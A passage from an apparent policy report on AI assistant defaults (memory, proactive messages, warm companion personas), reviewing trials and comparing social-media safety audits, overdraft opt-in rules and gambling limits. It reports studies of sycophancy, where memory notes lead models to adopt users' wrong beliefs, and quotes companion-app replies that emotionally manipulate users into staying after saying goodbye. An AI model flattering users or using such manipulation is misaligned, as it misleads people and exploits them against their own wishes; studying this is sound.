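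Fairplay's *Teen Accounts, Broken Promises* (2025) reports on tests of 47 Instagram safety tools, using accounts set up the way a parent might set up a new phone. Thirty tools no longer existed, didn't work, or took less than three minutes to get around. Nine worked with serious limitations, and eight worked as Meta described.

Five of Meta's seven tools for managing time failed in testing. The daily limit was only a reminder, which teenagers could snooze for the rest of the day. Meta had promised "nighttime nudges" after ten minutes of late-night use, but the testers never received one. To cut down notifications, users had to go through 50 switches on 10 screens.

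Fairplay campaigns for stricter laws, and Meta called the findings "dangerously speculative", according to the San Antonio Observer. The tests also don't show how often real teenagers come to harm. But a screen recording is strong evidence that a feature is missing, and a wider audit in 2026 found much the same. Northeastern University's *Most social media child safety features fail the test, Northeastern research finds* reports that 51 of 86 features on Instagram, TikTok, Snapchat and YouTube failed, including 20 of the 29 on Instagram. Only one in three tools against compulsive use worked. Northeastern researchers worked on both audits, so the second isn't fully independent of the first. Duffy's *More than half of social media child safety features aren’t working* reports that the companies mostly disputed the second audit, and TikTok said its own review showed that its features worked.

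### Removing a feature or adding a reminder

The table compares the changes for which there is a measure of use, and gives a rough equivalent in an assistant.

| Change | What people had to do to carry on | Effect on use | Rough equivalent in an assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netflix autoplay off | Press a button after each episode | 21 minutes a day less | Replies that don't end by suggesting what to do next |
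| TikTok's 60-minute limit | Enter a passcode | 1.5 minutes a day less | A reminder to take a break |
| Limits people set in Phone Dashboard | Usually wait, or stop for the day | 22 minutes a day less | A daily limit on a companion app, chosen in advance |
| Occasional instead of daily notifications | Nothing | No meaningful difference | Fewer proactive messages |

Removing autoplay on Netflix had a much larger effect than adding a reminder on TikTok. Some of that gap may come from the participants, since adults who join a study of their Netflix habits differ from teenagers on TikTok. Both changes required a decision, but Netflix without autoplay required one after every episode, when the story had reached a pause, and played nothing more until the viewer made it. A teenager who typed TikTok's passcode went back to the same endless feed. The effect seems to depend on whether the app stops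 doing what keeps people there.

Laura Edelson, who led the 2026 audit, came to a similar view. She told Northeastern University that safe defaults work very well, and that removing a risky service instead of restricting it also works very well for the youngest users. TikTok's version for children under 13, for example, has no comments or messages.

The Phone Dashboard experiment shows that a limit can work if people choose it calmly and can't cancel it on impulse. Allcott and colleagues also randomly varied how easily participants could extend a limit. Some could extend it at once, others had to wait two, five or 20 minutes, and others couldn't extend it at all. The researchers are still analysing this comparison, which may show how firm a limit has to be. If a two-minute wait turns out to provide most of the benefit, companies could offer helpful limits that people can still extend.

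People's willingness to keep a setting didn't reliably indicate whether it changed their behaviour. Nearly all teenagers stayed in Instagram's restrictions, many of which didn't work. Half the Netflix group wanted to undo a change that had cut their viewing sharply.

### From video feeds to conversations

A chatbot waits for the user after every reply, so a conversation has the pause that autoplay removes. A company can make that pause a weaker stopping point by having the assistant end each answer with a question or an offer. The Netflix result is a reason to expect this to lengthen conversations, though typing an answer takes more effort than letting a video play.

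Autoplay made sessions longer but had no detectable effect on the time between them. Proactive messages like the Maestro's are meant to start new sessions, so this result provides little evidence about them. None of these experiments tested anything like memory or a companion persona.

Time spent is also harder to interpret for an assistant than for a video app. Someone who spends twenty fewer minutes on TikTok may have wanted just that, but someone who spends twenty fewer minutes with ChatGPT may have finished her tax return early or given up on it. Allcott and colleagues suggest a better way to judge a feature. In their sense, it is addictive if people use it in the moment but would rather not have it when they choose in advance, and engaging if it makes them want more time with the product even when they plan ahead.

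An AI company could apply this test to its companion personas. It would ask adult users how much time they wanted to spend chatting, then randomly assign them to one of four versions for twelve weeks:

- the usual product, with unprompted follow-up messages on
- the same product with those messages off unless the user turns them on
- the usual product plus an hourly reminder that users can dismiss
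- the usual product plus a daily limit that users set themselves, with a two-minute wait to extend it.

The best version would bring people's use closest to what they had said they wanted, without making the product less useful to them. The company should then restore the usual settings and keep measuring for six weeks, because the payment experiment suggests that habits outlast the change that caused them. It should also record who started each conversation. Netflix's researchers make a similar distinction in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption* (2026), between viewing that began with a recommendation and viewing that began with a search.

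Such a trial needs more people than most academics can recruit. If the standard deviation of use between people is about equal to the average, about 600 people per group would usually be enough to detect a drop of 16%, the effect of Phone Dashboard's limits, but detecting a drop as small as TikTok's would take about 80,000 per group. A large company has enough users for this. The Netflix researchers could measure a rise of 0.21% in the number of days on which people watched something.

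A few test accounts are enough to check whether a setting works. An outside tester could tell an assistant about a peanut allergy, delete the chat and the assistant's saved memories, turn memory off, and ask for a snack recipe in a new conversation. If the assistant leaves out peanuts and cites the allergy, the setting has failed.

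## Whether memory, proactive messages and personas help or harm users

A default setting matters only to the extent that the feature it controls affects users. Several randomised trials have followed chatbot users for weeks, but many test a whole product, with memory, manner and other features combined. Only a few change one feature and keep the rest the same.

### Memory and usefulness

Two trials that gave memory to randomly chosen users found no increase in how useful they thought the chatbot was. Supporters of memory say it saves people from repeating themselves and fits answers to their circumstances.

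Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026), in *Tailored to you*, had 992 people ask a chatbot for relationship advice for 15 to 20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot received a summary of the person's earlier sessions, another's received a profile drawn from a questionnaire, and the third's started afresh each day. All three groups found the chatbot more useful as the days went on, and memory didn't speed this up.

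*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) reports a longer trial run at Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday, and the researchers randomly chose whose chatbot could see earlier conversations. Participants rated that version's memory at 83.6 out of 100, against 33.0 for the version without access, but found it no more helpful, engaging or likeable.

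Neither result shows that memory is useless, because neither trial tested long pieces of work, where memory ought to help most. The researchers chose the topics, so nobody returned to a half-written thesis or a camera they had described earlier.

OpenAI's argument that memory can reveal danger across several chats is sound, but no one seems to have published data on how often memory helps an assistant detect a risk it would miss in a single chat, or how often it leads to a false alarm. To measure this, clinicians could label sequences of chats as worrying or harmless, and researchers could then compare an assistant's judgments with and without access to the earlier chats.

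The same two trials provide little evidence that memory by itself makes people attached to a chatbot. In the Google DeepMind study, people whose chatbot had memory felt no closer to it than people whose chatbot had none, and were no more likely to accept impossible suggestions from it. In the British trial, memory had no effect on emotional or social health over the month, but it made people see the chatbot as slightly more of a friend (3 points on a 100-point scale) and AI as somewhat more conscious (4.5 points).

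Akbulut and colleagues found that the number of personal details in people's messages rose faster from day to day in the memory group, although people in that group didn't report opening up more. The average count was 3.34 with memory and 3.04 without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. If the effect is real, chatbots with memory collect more personal details partly because memory encourages people to share more. But the memory group's chatbot also had different instructions, and its users were already less inclined to take its advice on the first day, before it had anything to remember, so not every difference in this study comes from memory.

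### Stored beliefs and agreeable answers

The evidence against memory is stronger in studies that test the model than in studies that test users. Sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with users or flatter them at the expense of accuracy, occurs even without memory. California's Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2026) cites a study in which AI answers endorsed deceptive, harmful or illegal behaviour 49% more often than people did. But memory gives a model more of the user's opinions to agree with.

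*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2025) used two weeks of real chats from 38 American students, who asked an average of 90 questions each. The researchers gave five models personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and checked whether each model found any fault with the person asking. With a memory profile of the student in its context, Gemini 2.5 Pro became 45% more agreeable, Claude Sonnet 4 33% and GPT 4.1 Mini 16%. Llama 4 Scout and GPT 5.1 didn't change significantly. But Llama 4 Scout became 15% more agreeable when its context held invented chats unrelated to the student, so some of the effect may come from long contexts in general.

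A second experiment used questions with right answers. Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (2026), in *Recalling Too Well*, wrote artificial conversations in which a user holds a plausible misconception about science, medicine or morals. They fed these to three commercial memory systems, which extract short notes for a model to use later. Their measure was

sycophancy = questions switched to the user's wrong answer ÷ questions the model got right with no context.

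On moral questions, GPT-5.2's rate was 5.7% when it could read the whole earlier conversation and between 18% and 41% when it had only the extracted notes. The increase was much smaller on science questions, from 1.1% to between 2.6% and 3.7%.

The notes did more damage than the full conversation because a memory system might record a user's belief but drop the assistant's explanation of why it's wrong. With one system, the assistant's objections made almost no difference, but that system's rate fell from 42% to 7% when the user had admitted the mistake. But on moral questions where the user had been right and the model wrong, the notes led the model to the correct answer 72% to 87% of the time.

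Including the assistant's side of the conversation in the notes, or storing a summary of the whole exchange, reduced the problem substantially. These are repairs a company can make without touching the default. (Assistants such as ChatGPT use their own memory systems, so their rates could be better or worse.)

*Agents Don't Just Agree, They Remember* (2026) describes how the error can persist through memory. The assistant accepts a doubtful claim, saves it to the user's profile, and relies on it in a later chat, where nobody can see how it got there. This is harder to challenge than a flattering answer the user notices, because she may never learn that an old note shaped the new answer.

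The content of a stored note matters more than its presence. In *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a note about houseplants had no detectable effect on which news outlets six models cited. Notes about preferred outlets, Republican identity or distrust of the media did change the citations, in some comparisons by more than 35 percentage points. This may please a user who asked for her favourite newspapers, but it can also change the news given to a user who once mentioned how she votes and never asked for different sources.

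Two studies suggest that a sycophantic assistant can harm users' relationships with other people. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to discuss personal matters for three weeks with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or with none. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were less satisfied with their real social contacts afterwards than those with the neutral one (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale), though they spent just as much time with others. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), sycophantic advice made people less willing to repair a quarrel and more inclined to use the chatbot again. When Ibrahim's team let 500 people try all three styles of chatbot, 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, so its popularity is poor evidence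 that it benefits users.

Some evidence suggests that memory makes assistants more flattering, and some that flattery makes users less satisfied with their friends, but nobody has tested the whole sequence. Ibrahim's chatbots had no memory, and in the British trial memory did not change social health. Any effect memory has through flattery is therefore probably small for most people, at least in the first month.

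### When the assistant writes first

No published trial seems to have randomly assigned people to an assistant that sends proactive messages and then measured their well-being. The existing evidence is mostly about whether people respond to the messages.

Researchers have tested proactive assistance more on programmers than on any other group. In *Assistance or Disruption?* (2025), programmers felt more productive but also more disrupted with a coding assistant that stepped in unasked. Timing explains some of the disruption. *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI* (2026) recorded 229 interventions over five days. Developers took up 52% of offers made just after they had saved a finished piece of work. After they had turned down an edit, they took up only 31% of offers and dismissed 62%.

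Reminders from health chatbots may help people complete more of a program. In *Effectiveness of Topic-Based Chatbots on Mental Health Self-Care and Mental Well-Being*, 85 people who received push notifications completed an average of 7.86 of ten short chatbot courses, against 5.11 for the 55 who didn't. Unless the researchers assigned the notifications at random, the difference may be due to more motivated people having them switched on. In *A Conversational Agent (PracticePal)*, a study of a chatbot that supports depression treatment in rural India, only 15% of sessions began within an hour of a reminder, and patients started the rest themselves.

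A companion's unprompted remarks seem less welcome. The system in *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026) generated 57,038 possible thoughts and expressed 441 of them unprompted. A filter blocked most of the others, often because they repeated a recent theme. Users answered 92 of the 441 remarks within an hour, about one in five.

Commercial companion apps have reasons to be less restrained. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an audit of such apps, found that all of them encouraged regular visits, such as by sending notifications or expressing worry when the user had been away. Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for turning on notifications, so their opt-in rates reflect the appeal of the reward as well as that of the notifications.

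### What companions reply to a goodbye

The best experiment on attempts to prolong use tested how companion apps reply when a user says goodbye. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), a language model played the user in 200 short chats on each of six apps and said goodbye after four exchanges. The researchers then classified the replies. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies used emotional manipulation, with rates from 13.5% on Chai to 59% on PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, never used it.

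The researchers then tested five of the tactics on 1,161 American adults. Each person chatted with a companion for 15 minutes, said goodbye, received one of the replies in the table or a polite farewell, and could then leave or stay.

| Tactic | Example of the reply | Share of manipulative replies in the apps | Time stayed after goodbye | Messages sent after goodbye |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (polite farewell) | "Goodbye and take care" | – | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
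| Leaving too soon | "You're leaving already?" | 34% | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Neglect | "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 21% | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Pressure to respond | "Wait, what? You're just going to leave?" | 20% | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Fear of missing out | "before you go, I want to say one more thing" | 16% | 98 seconds | 3.60 |
| Restraint | "No, you're not going" | 13% | 63 seconds | 1.59 |

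(In another 3% of manipulative replies, the companion carried on as if nobody had said goodbye. The shares add up to more than 100%, presumably because some replies combined tactics.)

Every tactic kept people chatting after they said they were leaving, but not because they were enjoying themselves. The fear-of-missing-out reply made them curious, while the others tended to make them angry enough to answer back. In a sample of the chats that continued, three-quarters of people repeated that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who offered to talk again after 8 p.m.

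The paper's headline figure, an increase of up to 14 times, is measured against a very low baseline. The most effective reply, which appealed to fear of missing out, kept people for about 80 seconds longer on one occasion in a paid study. It is unknown whether it would keep working on someone who hears it every night. More worryingly, people shown this reply in a separate survey were no more inclined to quit the app than people shown a neutral one, while replies that pleaded with users or tried to restrain them did make people more inclined to quit. A company that tracked only complaints and cancellations would therefore drop the pleading and restraint but keep the fear-of-missing-out reply.

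De Freitas advises the company behind Flourish and owns shares in it, according to the disclosures in a later trial of the app, which is a reason for caution about Flourish's clean record. The experiment doesn't depend on the comparison with Flourish. It also doesn't show what effect a message the next morning would have, because the participants were already in the conversation.

### Companions and loneliness

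The main benefit people claim for personas is company. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) reviews experiments in which talking to an AI companion temporarily relieved loneliness. It helped more than watching YouTube or using a task-based assistant, and about as much as talking to a stranger. Feeling heard seemed to explain the effect.

*AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which 486 American students either got access to the Flourish app for six weeks or were put on a waiting list. Two of the researchers work for the company behind the app. "Proactive" in the title means preventive. Loneliness fell in both groups, but slightly faster among students with the app, who also reported more positive feelings. Depression and anxiety didn't change significantly. The app centres on a chatbot called Sunnie but also sets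 exercises, such as complimenting somebody, so comparing it with a waiting list can't show whether the benefits came from the persona, the exercises or the pleasure of getting something new.

Studies with tougher comparisons find less benefit from companion chatbots. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) reports on 296 new university students who spent two weeks texting another student, chatting with a supportive AI friend or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only those who texted a person became less lonely. The paired students had met briefly beforehand, which may have helped them. Guingrich and Graziano (2025), in *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, compared three weeks of Replika with three weeks of word games and found no overall effect on people's social health.

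An AI companion can probably reduce a user's loneliness for an evening, but the evidence that it does so over a month comes mainly from an app designed to encourage people to reconnect with each other.

### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the trial that people most often cite as proof that chatbots make heavy users lonely. OpenAI and MIT asked 981 adults to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more expressive, engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or free choice). They measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, meaning compulsive use that causes trouble elsewhere in life.

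The randomly assigned conditions changed how long people talked. They spent 4.35 minutes a day with text, compared with 5.56 with the neutral voice and 6.16 with the engaging one. Effects on well-being were much less clear. The first version of the paper linked both voices to slightly less loneliness and dependence than text, but only after adjusting for time spent, which the voices had increased. That adjustment can create differences that the conditions did not cause. A later version reports no significant effects of the assigned conditions on these outcomes.

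The study's best-known result is a correlation. People who chose to spend more time with ChatGPT ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable than those who spent less, even after adjusting for their starting levels. Because participants weren't assigned to heavy use, something else could explain the difference. A breakup in the second week, for example, might lead someone to talk to ChatGPT more and also make them lonelier. Average loneliness fell during the study, but every group used a chatbot, so the time of year could explain the fall.

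Other correlational studies have similar findings and the same weakness. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) links sustained companionship with AI to lower well-being, and Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower well-being among people with few social ties who seek emotional support from companions.

### Changing only the manner

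The British trial comes closest to testing a persona by itself. Kirk and colleagues used a steering vector, a numerical adjustment to a model's internal activity. Raising the setting made the model joke, claim to have feelings and express personal interest in the user, while lowering it made the model cold and formal. The underlying model stayed the same, and each participant got one of five settings for the whole month.

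In the first session, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. People also showed more attachment to the warm versions. Their sadness when conversations ended was 6 points higher than with the cold versions, and this difference grew over the month. Their intentions to seek AI companionship in future were also about 6 points higher. The warm manner improved people's mood just after a chat, though by less each time, and had no measurable effect on their emotional or social health.

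For every 23 people who used a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one, about one additional person came to want it more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. This pattern falls far short of addiction, and most participants did not show it.

Attachment peaked when the model was moderately friendly, halfway up the scale, and fell when it became gushing. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already about a quarter of the way up. A company could therefore reach the most habit-forming style by making its neutral style a little friendlier, without offering anything called a companion. However, the study covered only a month of short, assigned conversations with healthy adults, so it can't rule out benefit or harm to people who talk to a persona for hours.

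### Going without AI altogether

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants entirely, some for two weeks and the others for one day. They blocked more than thirty assistants in the participants' browsers. Compared with the one-day group, the two-week group became less lonely by about 0.1 standard deviations and saw more people in person. General well-being and working hours didn't change.

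The effect is small, and the participants knew which group they were in. But 84% of them mainly used ChatGPT for practical work, and some said that without it they had asked friends or colleagues instead. The benefit did not depend on how many minutes a day they had used AI, which doesn't fit well with the idea that only heavy users lose out. If an assistant replaces human company simply because it is useful, changing its persona won't help much, and improving its memory could make the problem worse.

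The table sorts the randomised studies by what they varied.

| Study | What the researchers varied | How well it isolates a feature | Main effect on people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kirk and colleagues | Memory | Memory alone | No change in health; slightly more friend-like |
| Kirk and colleagues | Warm or cold manner | Manner alone | More attachment; no change in health |
| Akbulut and colleagues | Memory | Memory plus different instructions | No change in closeness; perhaps more disclosure |
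| Ibrahim and colleagues | Agreeable or neutral manner | Manner alone | Less satisfaction with social life |
| De Freitas and colleagues | Reply to a goodbye | A single message | Longer chats |
| Fang and colleagues | Voice, manner and topic | Partly, since voice and manner changed together | Longer chats with voice; unclear effect on well-being |
| Cachia and colleagues | Flourish or a waiting list | Whole product | Slightly less loneliness |
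| UBC | AI friend, student or journal | Whole product | No benefit from the AI friend |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | Whole product | No overall effect |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | All assistants at once | Slightly less loneliness without AI |

### A trial that would settle it

These studies all varied the feature itself, not its default setting. A company could test the default and the feature together by randomly assigning adults with new accounts to one of eight combinations of starting settings: memory on or off, proactive messages on or off, and a warm or neutral manner. Users could change any setting afterwards. Each feature's comparison would use the whole sample, because half of all accounts would start with each of its two settings.

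Participants would agree to regular surveys before learning anything about their version, and would report their loneliness, mood and time spent with other people at the start, after a month and after six months. The six-month survey is needed because the appeal of a warm manner faded within weeks while attachment grew. The company would also measure each feature's intended benefits, such as tasks finished with the help of memory and useful alerts from proactive messages, and would test each assistant for sycophancy.

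The difference in well-being between the two defaults is what a regulator choosing a default needs. The effect of the feature on the people whose setting the default decides is larger:

effect of the feature = difference in well-being ÷ difference in the share with the feature on.

If 95% of users have memory on under one default and 30% under the other, as in the earlier hypothetical, and average loneliness differs by 0.065 standard deviations, then memory changed loneliness by 0.065 ÷ 0.65, or 0.1 standard deviations, among people whose setting depended on the default. A trial with about 7,400 participants would usually be large enough to detect this. The calculation assumes that the default affects people only by turning memory on, so the company couldn't pester the opt-in group with prompts during the trial. The company should also publish its plan in advance and let outside researchers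 analyse the data, since it would have a financial interest in the result.

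## Whether opt-in protects vulnerable users

Willis warns that the people who leave a protective default may be the ones who need it most. If she is right, opt-in could reduce a feature's average harm and still fail to protect most of the people the feature harms.

Vulnerable users fall into at least four groups, and a default that suits one may not suit another. People with little technical knowledge probably keep the default setting. Isolated heavy users are more likely to look for the feature. Someone in crisis may change a setting they chose sensibly months ago. Minors can often work the menus better than their parents, which is one reason to lock their settings. Some people, such as an isolated 15-year-old, belong to several groups.

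Nobody seems to have tested these descriptions on people who use assistants, but research on financial decisions bears on the first two.

### The people defaults move most

The case for protective defaults is strongest for people who know little about the choice. In *Do Nudges Reduce Disparities?* (2021), Mrkva, Posner and colleagues gave 825 people five financial decisions that each had a mathematically best answer, such as which of two credit card debts to pay off first. People chose the best answer 78% of the time when the survey preselected it, 71% when it preselected nothing and 62% when it preselected a worse answer.

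The defaults had more than twice as much effect on people in the lower half of socioeconomic status (a mix of income, education and occupation) as on people in the upper half. They also had more effect on people who scored badly on financial knowledge or arithmetic, and those skills seemed to account for most of the difference by status. Good defaults therefore narrowed the gap between the two halves, and bad ones did the most harm to the people who knew least. Yet participants expected to do about equally well with a good default (65%) and a bad one (64%).

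How much a default helps someone seems to depend on their knowledge of the subject at hand. When Mrkva and colleagues asked 305 people about precautions against COVID-19, preselecting the right answer again helped people of low status most. Skill with health-related numbers changed the size of the effect, but financial knowledge had no detectable influence. For a memory setting, the relevant knowledge would be how assistants store and use information, which plenty of well-educated people lack.

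Socioeconomic status predicted who would keep a default less reliably than financial knowledge did. In a later experiment that included business students, status made no difference, though financial knowledge still did. Outside the experiments, though, among 753 Americans whose employers had automatically enrolled them in a pension, those of lower status were also more likely to say they had kept the default terms.

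These results support opt-in for people with little technical knowledge, and they are an equally strong reason not to turn risky features on by default. But nobody in these studies pressed participants to change the default. Experiments on dark patterns, which do involve such pressure, have produced conflicting results on whether less educated people are easier to influence.

### The overdraft rule of 2010

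The best real-world test of a protective default that companies disliked comes from American banks. An overdraft happens when a payment takes an account below zero and the bank covers the difference, usually for a fixed fee. In 2006 the median fee was $27 and the median overdraft on a debit card was about $20. A customer who repaid a $20 overdraft within a week was paying the equivalent of more than 7,000% annual interest.

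A small group of customers pays most of these fees. Staff of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), an American regulator, found that 9% of accounts at the large banks they studied paid 79% of the fees for overdrafts and rejected payments (Low, Nagypál and colleagues, 2017, *Data Point*).

In 2009 the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, decided that from the summer of 2010 banks could charge overdraft fees on cash withdrawals and one-off debit card purchases only if the customer had opted in. The rule did not cover cheques or regular payments. The Federal Reserve expected people to keep the new default, citing research on automatic pension enrolment. To prevent evasion, it required banks to describe the fee in a separate notice, confirm the customer's choice, and offer the same account terms to people who refused.

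Many banks then campaigned to get customers to opt in, as Willis describes. They posted stamped cards that needed a single tick, added an opt-in button to cash machines and stationed staff beside the machines to persuade customers. Some blocked online banking until the customer answered. New customers had to tick a box to accept or decline, which the rule allowed, so an active choice replaced the default. Banks telephoned frequent overdrafters at home, and at least one paid its staff a bonus for signing up customers who had used overdrafts before.

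Banks also presented opting in to overdraft coverage as a way to avoid losing something. One flyer told customers to "STAY PROTECTED", and a bank employee said that almost everyone opted in when told it would keep their account as it was. Surveys suggest that many customers misunderstood the choice. In one, 60% of those who had opted in said they wanted to avoid a fee for declined card purchases, but there was no such fee. In another, almost half wanted to stop the marketing. In 2012, more than half of people who had recently paid an overdraft fee didn't believe they had opted in.

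The CFPB's *Study of Overdraft Programs* (2013) grouped accounts by how often they had run out of money in the six months before the rule, then checked which had opted in by the end of 2010. The fee columns compare the second half of 2010 with the first half.

| Overdrafts and rejected payments, January to June 2010 | Share of accounts | Opted in by December | Change in fees, opted in | Change in fees, stayed out |
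|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81.0% | 11.3% | – | – |
| 1 to 3 | 10.3% | 27.1% | +$28 | −$20 |
| 4 to 10 | 5.6% | 34.6% | +$6 | −$114 |
| More than 10 | 3.1% | 44.7% | −$107 | −$453 |

The heaviest overdrafters were four times as likely to opt in as people who never overdrew, but they also saved the most if they stayed out. Some of the $453 fall in fees among those who stayed out would have happened anyway, because people's worst six months are usually followed by better ones. Subtracting the fall among heavy overdrafters who opted in leaves a saving of about $347. The CFPB warns that even this may be too high if the people who opted in were those who expected more overdrafts.

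Later figures make it less likely that the two groups were different kinds of people. Low and colleagues compared frequent overdrafters who had opted in with those who hadn't, and found almost identical credit scores (medians of 571 and 573) and similar balances. The typical person who had opted in overdrew 22 times a year, compared with 18 for the other group, but paid $442 more in fees. Much of the gap came from card purchases made when the account had enough money to cover them, but settled when it didn't. The bank could charge for these only if the customer had opted in.

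Willis concludes that the default "dramatically failed" the frequent overdrafters it was meant to protect. That seems too harsh, because more than half of the heaviest overdrafters kept the default, and it saved them a good deal of money. But it protected them much less reliably than it did people who hardly needed it.

### Why the default slipped

The overdraft rule met all four of Willis's conditions for a "slippery" default, one that many people leave. The company has a motive to oppose the default and has access to customers, who find the choice confusing and are unsure what they want. Confusion and uncertainty usually keep people in the default, which suits the employer in a pension plan, but a company that opposes the default can use them to get people to leave it. The three reasons for keeping a default (endorsement, ease and endowment) can then become reasons to leave it. Banks told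 customers that most people preferred overdraft coverage, made agreeing easier than refusing repeatedly, and described the coverage as something customers already had.

*Rethinking Nudge* (Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar, 2021) reaches a similar conclusion by considering how hard it is for people to get information. More people keep a default if it is hard to leave, but they may leave it without learning whether they should if it is hard to understand.

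The differences between banks support Willis's argument. At the two banks with the highest opt-in rates, 65.6% of the heaviest overdrafters opted in, compared with 16.2% at the two with the lowest. The banks' customers may also have differed, but such a wide gap under the same rule suggests that the banks' selling affected how many opted in.

Banks knew which customers overdrew most and aimed their marketing at them. An AI company can likewise see which users talk to its companion app until three in the morning and market to them. But nine in ten people who had paid an overdraft fee said they had overdrawn by mistake, so hardly anyone was looking for the service. A lonely user, by contrast, may want a companion persona before any company tries to sell one. Rules against pestering would help users whom the company pressures into opting in, but they would do little for those who opt in because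 they want the feature.

Willis doesn't claim that everyone who opted in chose badly. People can make a good choice for a poor reason, and a companion may comfort some of the isolated users who turn it on.

### Fewer users, but more of them vulnerable

Opt-in can protect some vulnerable users and still leave a feature with a more vulnerable audience. As an invented example, suppose 1,000 people use an assistant and 100 of them are vulnerable to harm from its companion persona. If the persona is on by default and 90% of each group keep it, 90 vulnerable users and 810 others have it. If it is off by default, and 60% of the vulnerable users and 20% of the others turn it on, 60 vulnerable users and 180 others have it. The number of vulnerable users with the persona falls from 90 to 60, but their share of its audience rises from 10% to 25%.

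Making the companion persona opt-in reduces exposure by a third among vulnerable users and by 78% among other users. Vulnerable users therefore make up a larger share of the people using the persona, rising from 10% to 25%.

Opt-in leaves 30 fewer vulnerable people with the persona, so the higher percentage doesn't mean it has made things worse. But it also leaves 630 other people without the persona, or 21 for each vulnerable person it protects. Some of them would have liked it, though others won't miss it. The 30 are probably the vulnerable users who wanted the persona least, and they may not be the ones it would have harmed most. A company that earns a larger share of its revenue from vulnerable users also has more reason to design the persona around them.

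The overdraft figures show a similar but milder pattern. If we assume every account was exposed to the fees before the rule, exposure fell by 55% among the heaviest overdrafters and by 89% among people who never overdrew. So the heaviest overdrafters' share of exposed accounts rose from about 3% to about 9%.

### Limits on gambling deposits

Gambling companies also earn a lot from their heaviest customers, and several countries have tried limiting how much people can deposit. The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that tests nudges, ran an online trial with 2,114 British adults, among whom regular gamblers were overrepresented. Each person saw one of four screens for setting a deposit limit.

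| Screen | Average limit chosen |
|---|---|
| Optional, empty box | £77 |
| Compulsory, empty box | £80 |
| Compulsory, £50 already filled in | £62 |
| The same, with an extra step to change it | £57 |

Making people choose didn't lower the limits they set, but suggesting £50 did. The first average leaves out the 10% who set no limit. The trial didn't involve people's own deposits, and the averages can't show whether the people most at risk changed their limits as much as the others did.

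Most gamblers don't use voluntary limits. Only about one in five British accounts has a limit, and more than a third of those limits are above £50,000, which would protect very few people. The University of Sydney's *Voluntary betting controls are a bad gamble* (2021) reports similar reluctance among 40,000 Australian gamblers, of whom 6,000 set a limit. Most of those 6,000 kept to it for a year, but one in four loosened it.

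Limits may help heavy gamblers who accept them. Medical Xpress' *Voluntary limit-setting can keep intense online gamblers in check* (2020) describes a study of more than 49,500 online gamblers in which voluntary limits had the largest effects on the most intense players. Two of the three researchers worked for the company neccton. More fundamentally, people who choose a limit may already have decided to cut down.

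In *Encouraging and evaluating limit-setting among on-line gamblers*, Heirene and Gainsbury (2021) randomly assigned messages about limits and concluded that such messages may slightly increase the number of people who set one. People who set limits went on to bet and lose less than people who didn't, but they weren't randomly assigned to set limits, so the limits may not explain the difference. In Finland, prompting new customers to set a limit made no detectable difference to their losses over 90 days.

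Since May 2019, Australia has required betting companies to let every customer set a binding deposit limit and to prompt customers about it regularly. Each limit covers only one operator, according to Hing, Browne and colleagues (2021) in *A behavioural trial of voluntary opt-out pre-commitment*. A gambler who reaches it can open another site, so the Behavioural Insights Team recommends a single limit across all operators. A user who reaches a limit in one companion app could likewise switch to another.

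### Four ways to strengthen an opt-in

Supporters of opt-in can reply that these failures come from weak designs. Four additions might strengthen opt-in, though each suits some groups better than others.

Willis considers a waiting period, among other measures. Banks asked existing customers to opt in before the new default took effect, so they never found out whether they could manage without the fees. A week with the persona off would let a new user find out whether they could manage without it. The wait could also stop someone in crisis from turning the persona on in the middle of the night, although it wouldn't help if the persona was already on.

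A waiting period is less promising for isolated heavy users, who may be the most willing to wait. Suppose a week's wait deters a third of the people in each group of the invented example who would have opted in. The persona then has 40 vulnerable users and 120 others. Fewer people have it, but 25% of them are still vulnerable. To lower that percentage, the wait would have to deter a larger share of the vulnerable users than of the others.

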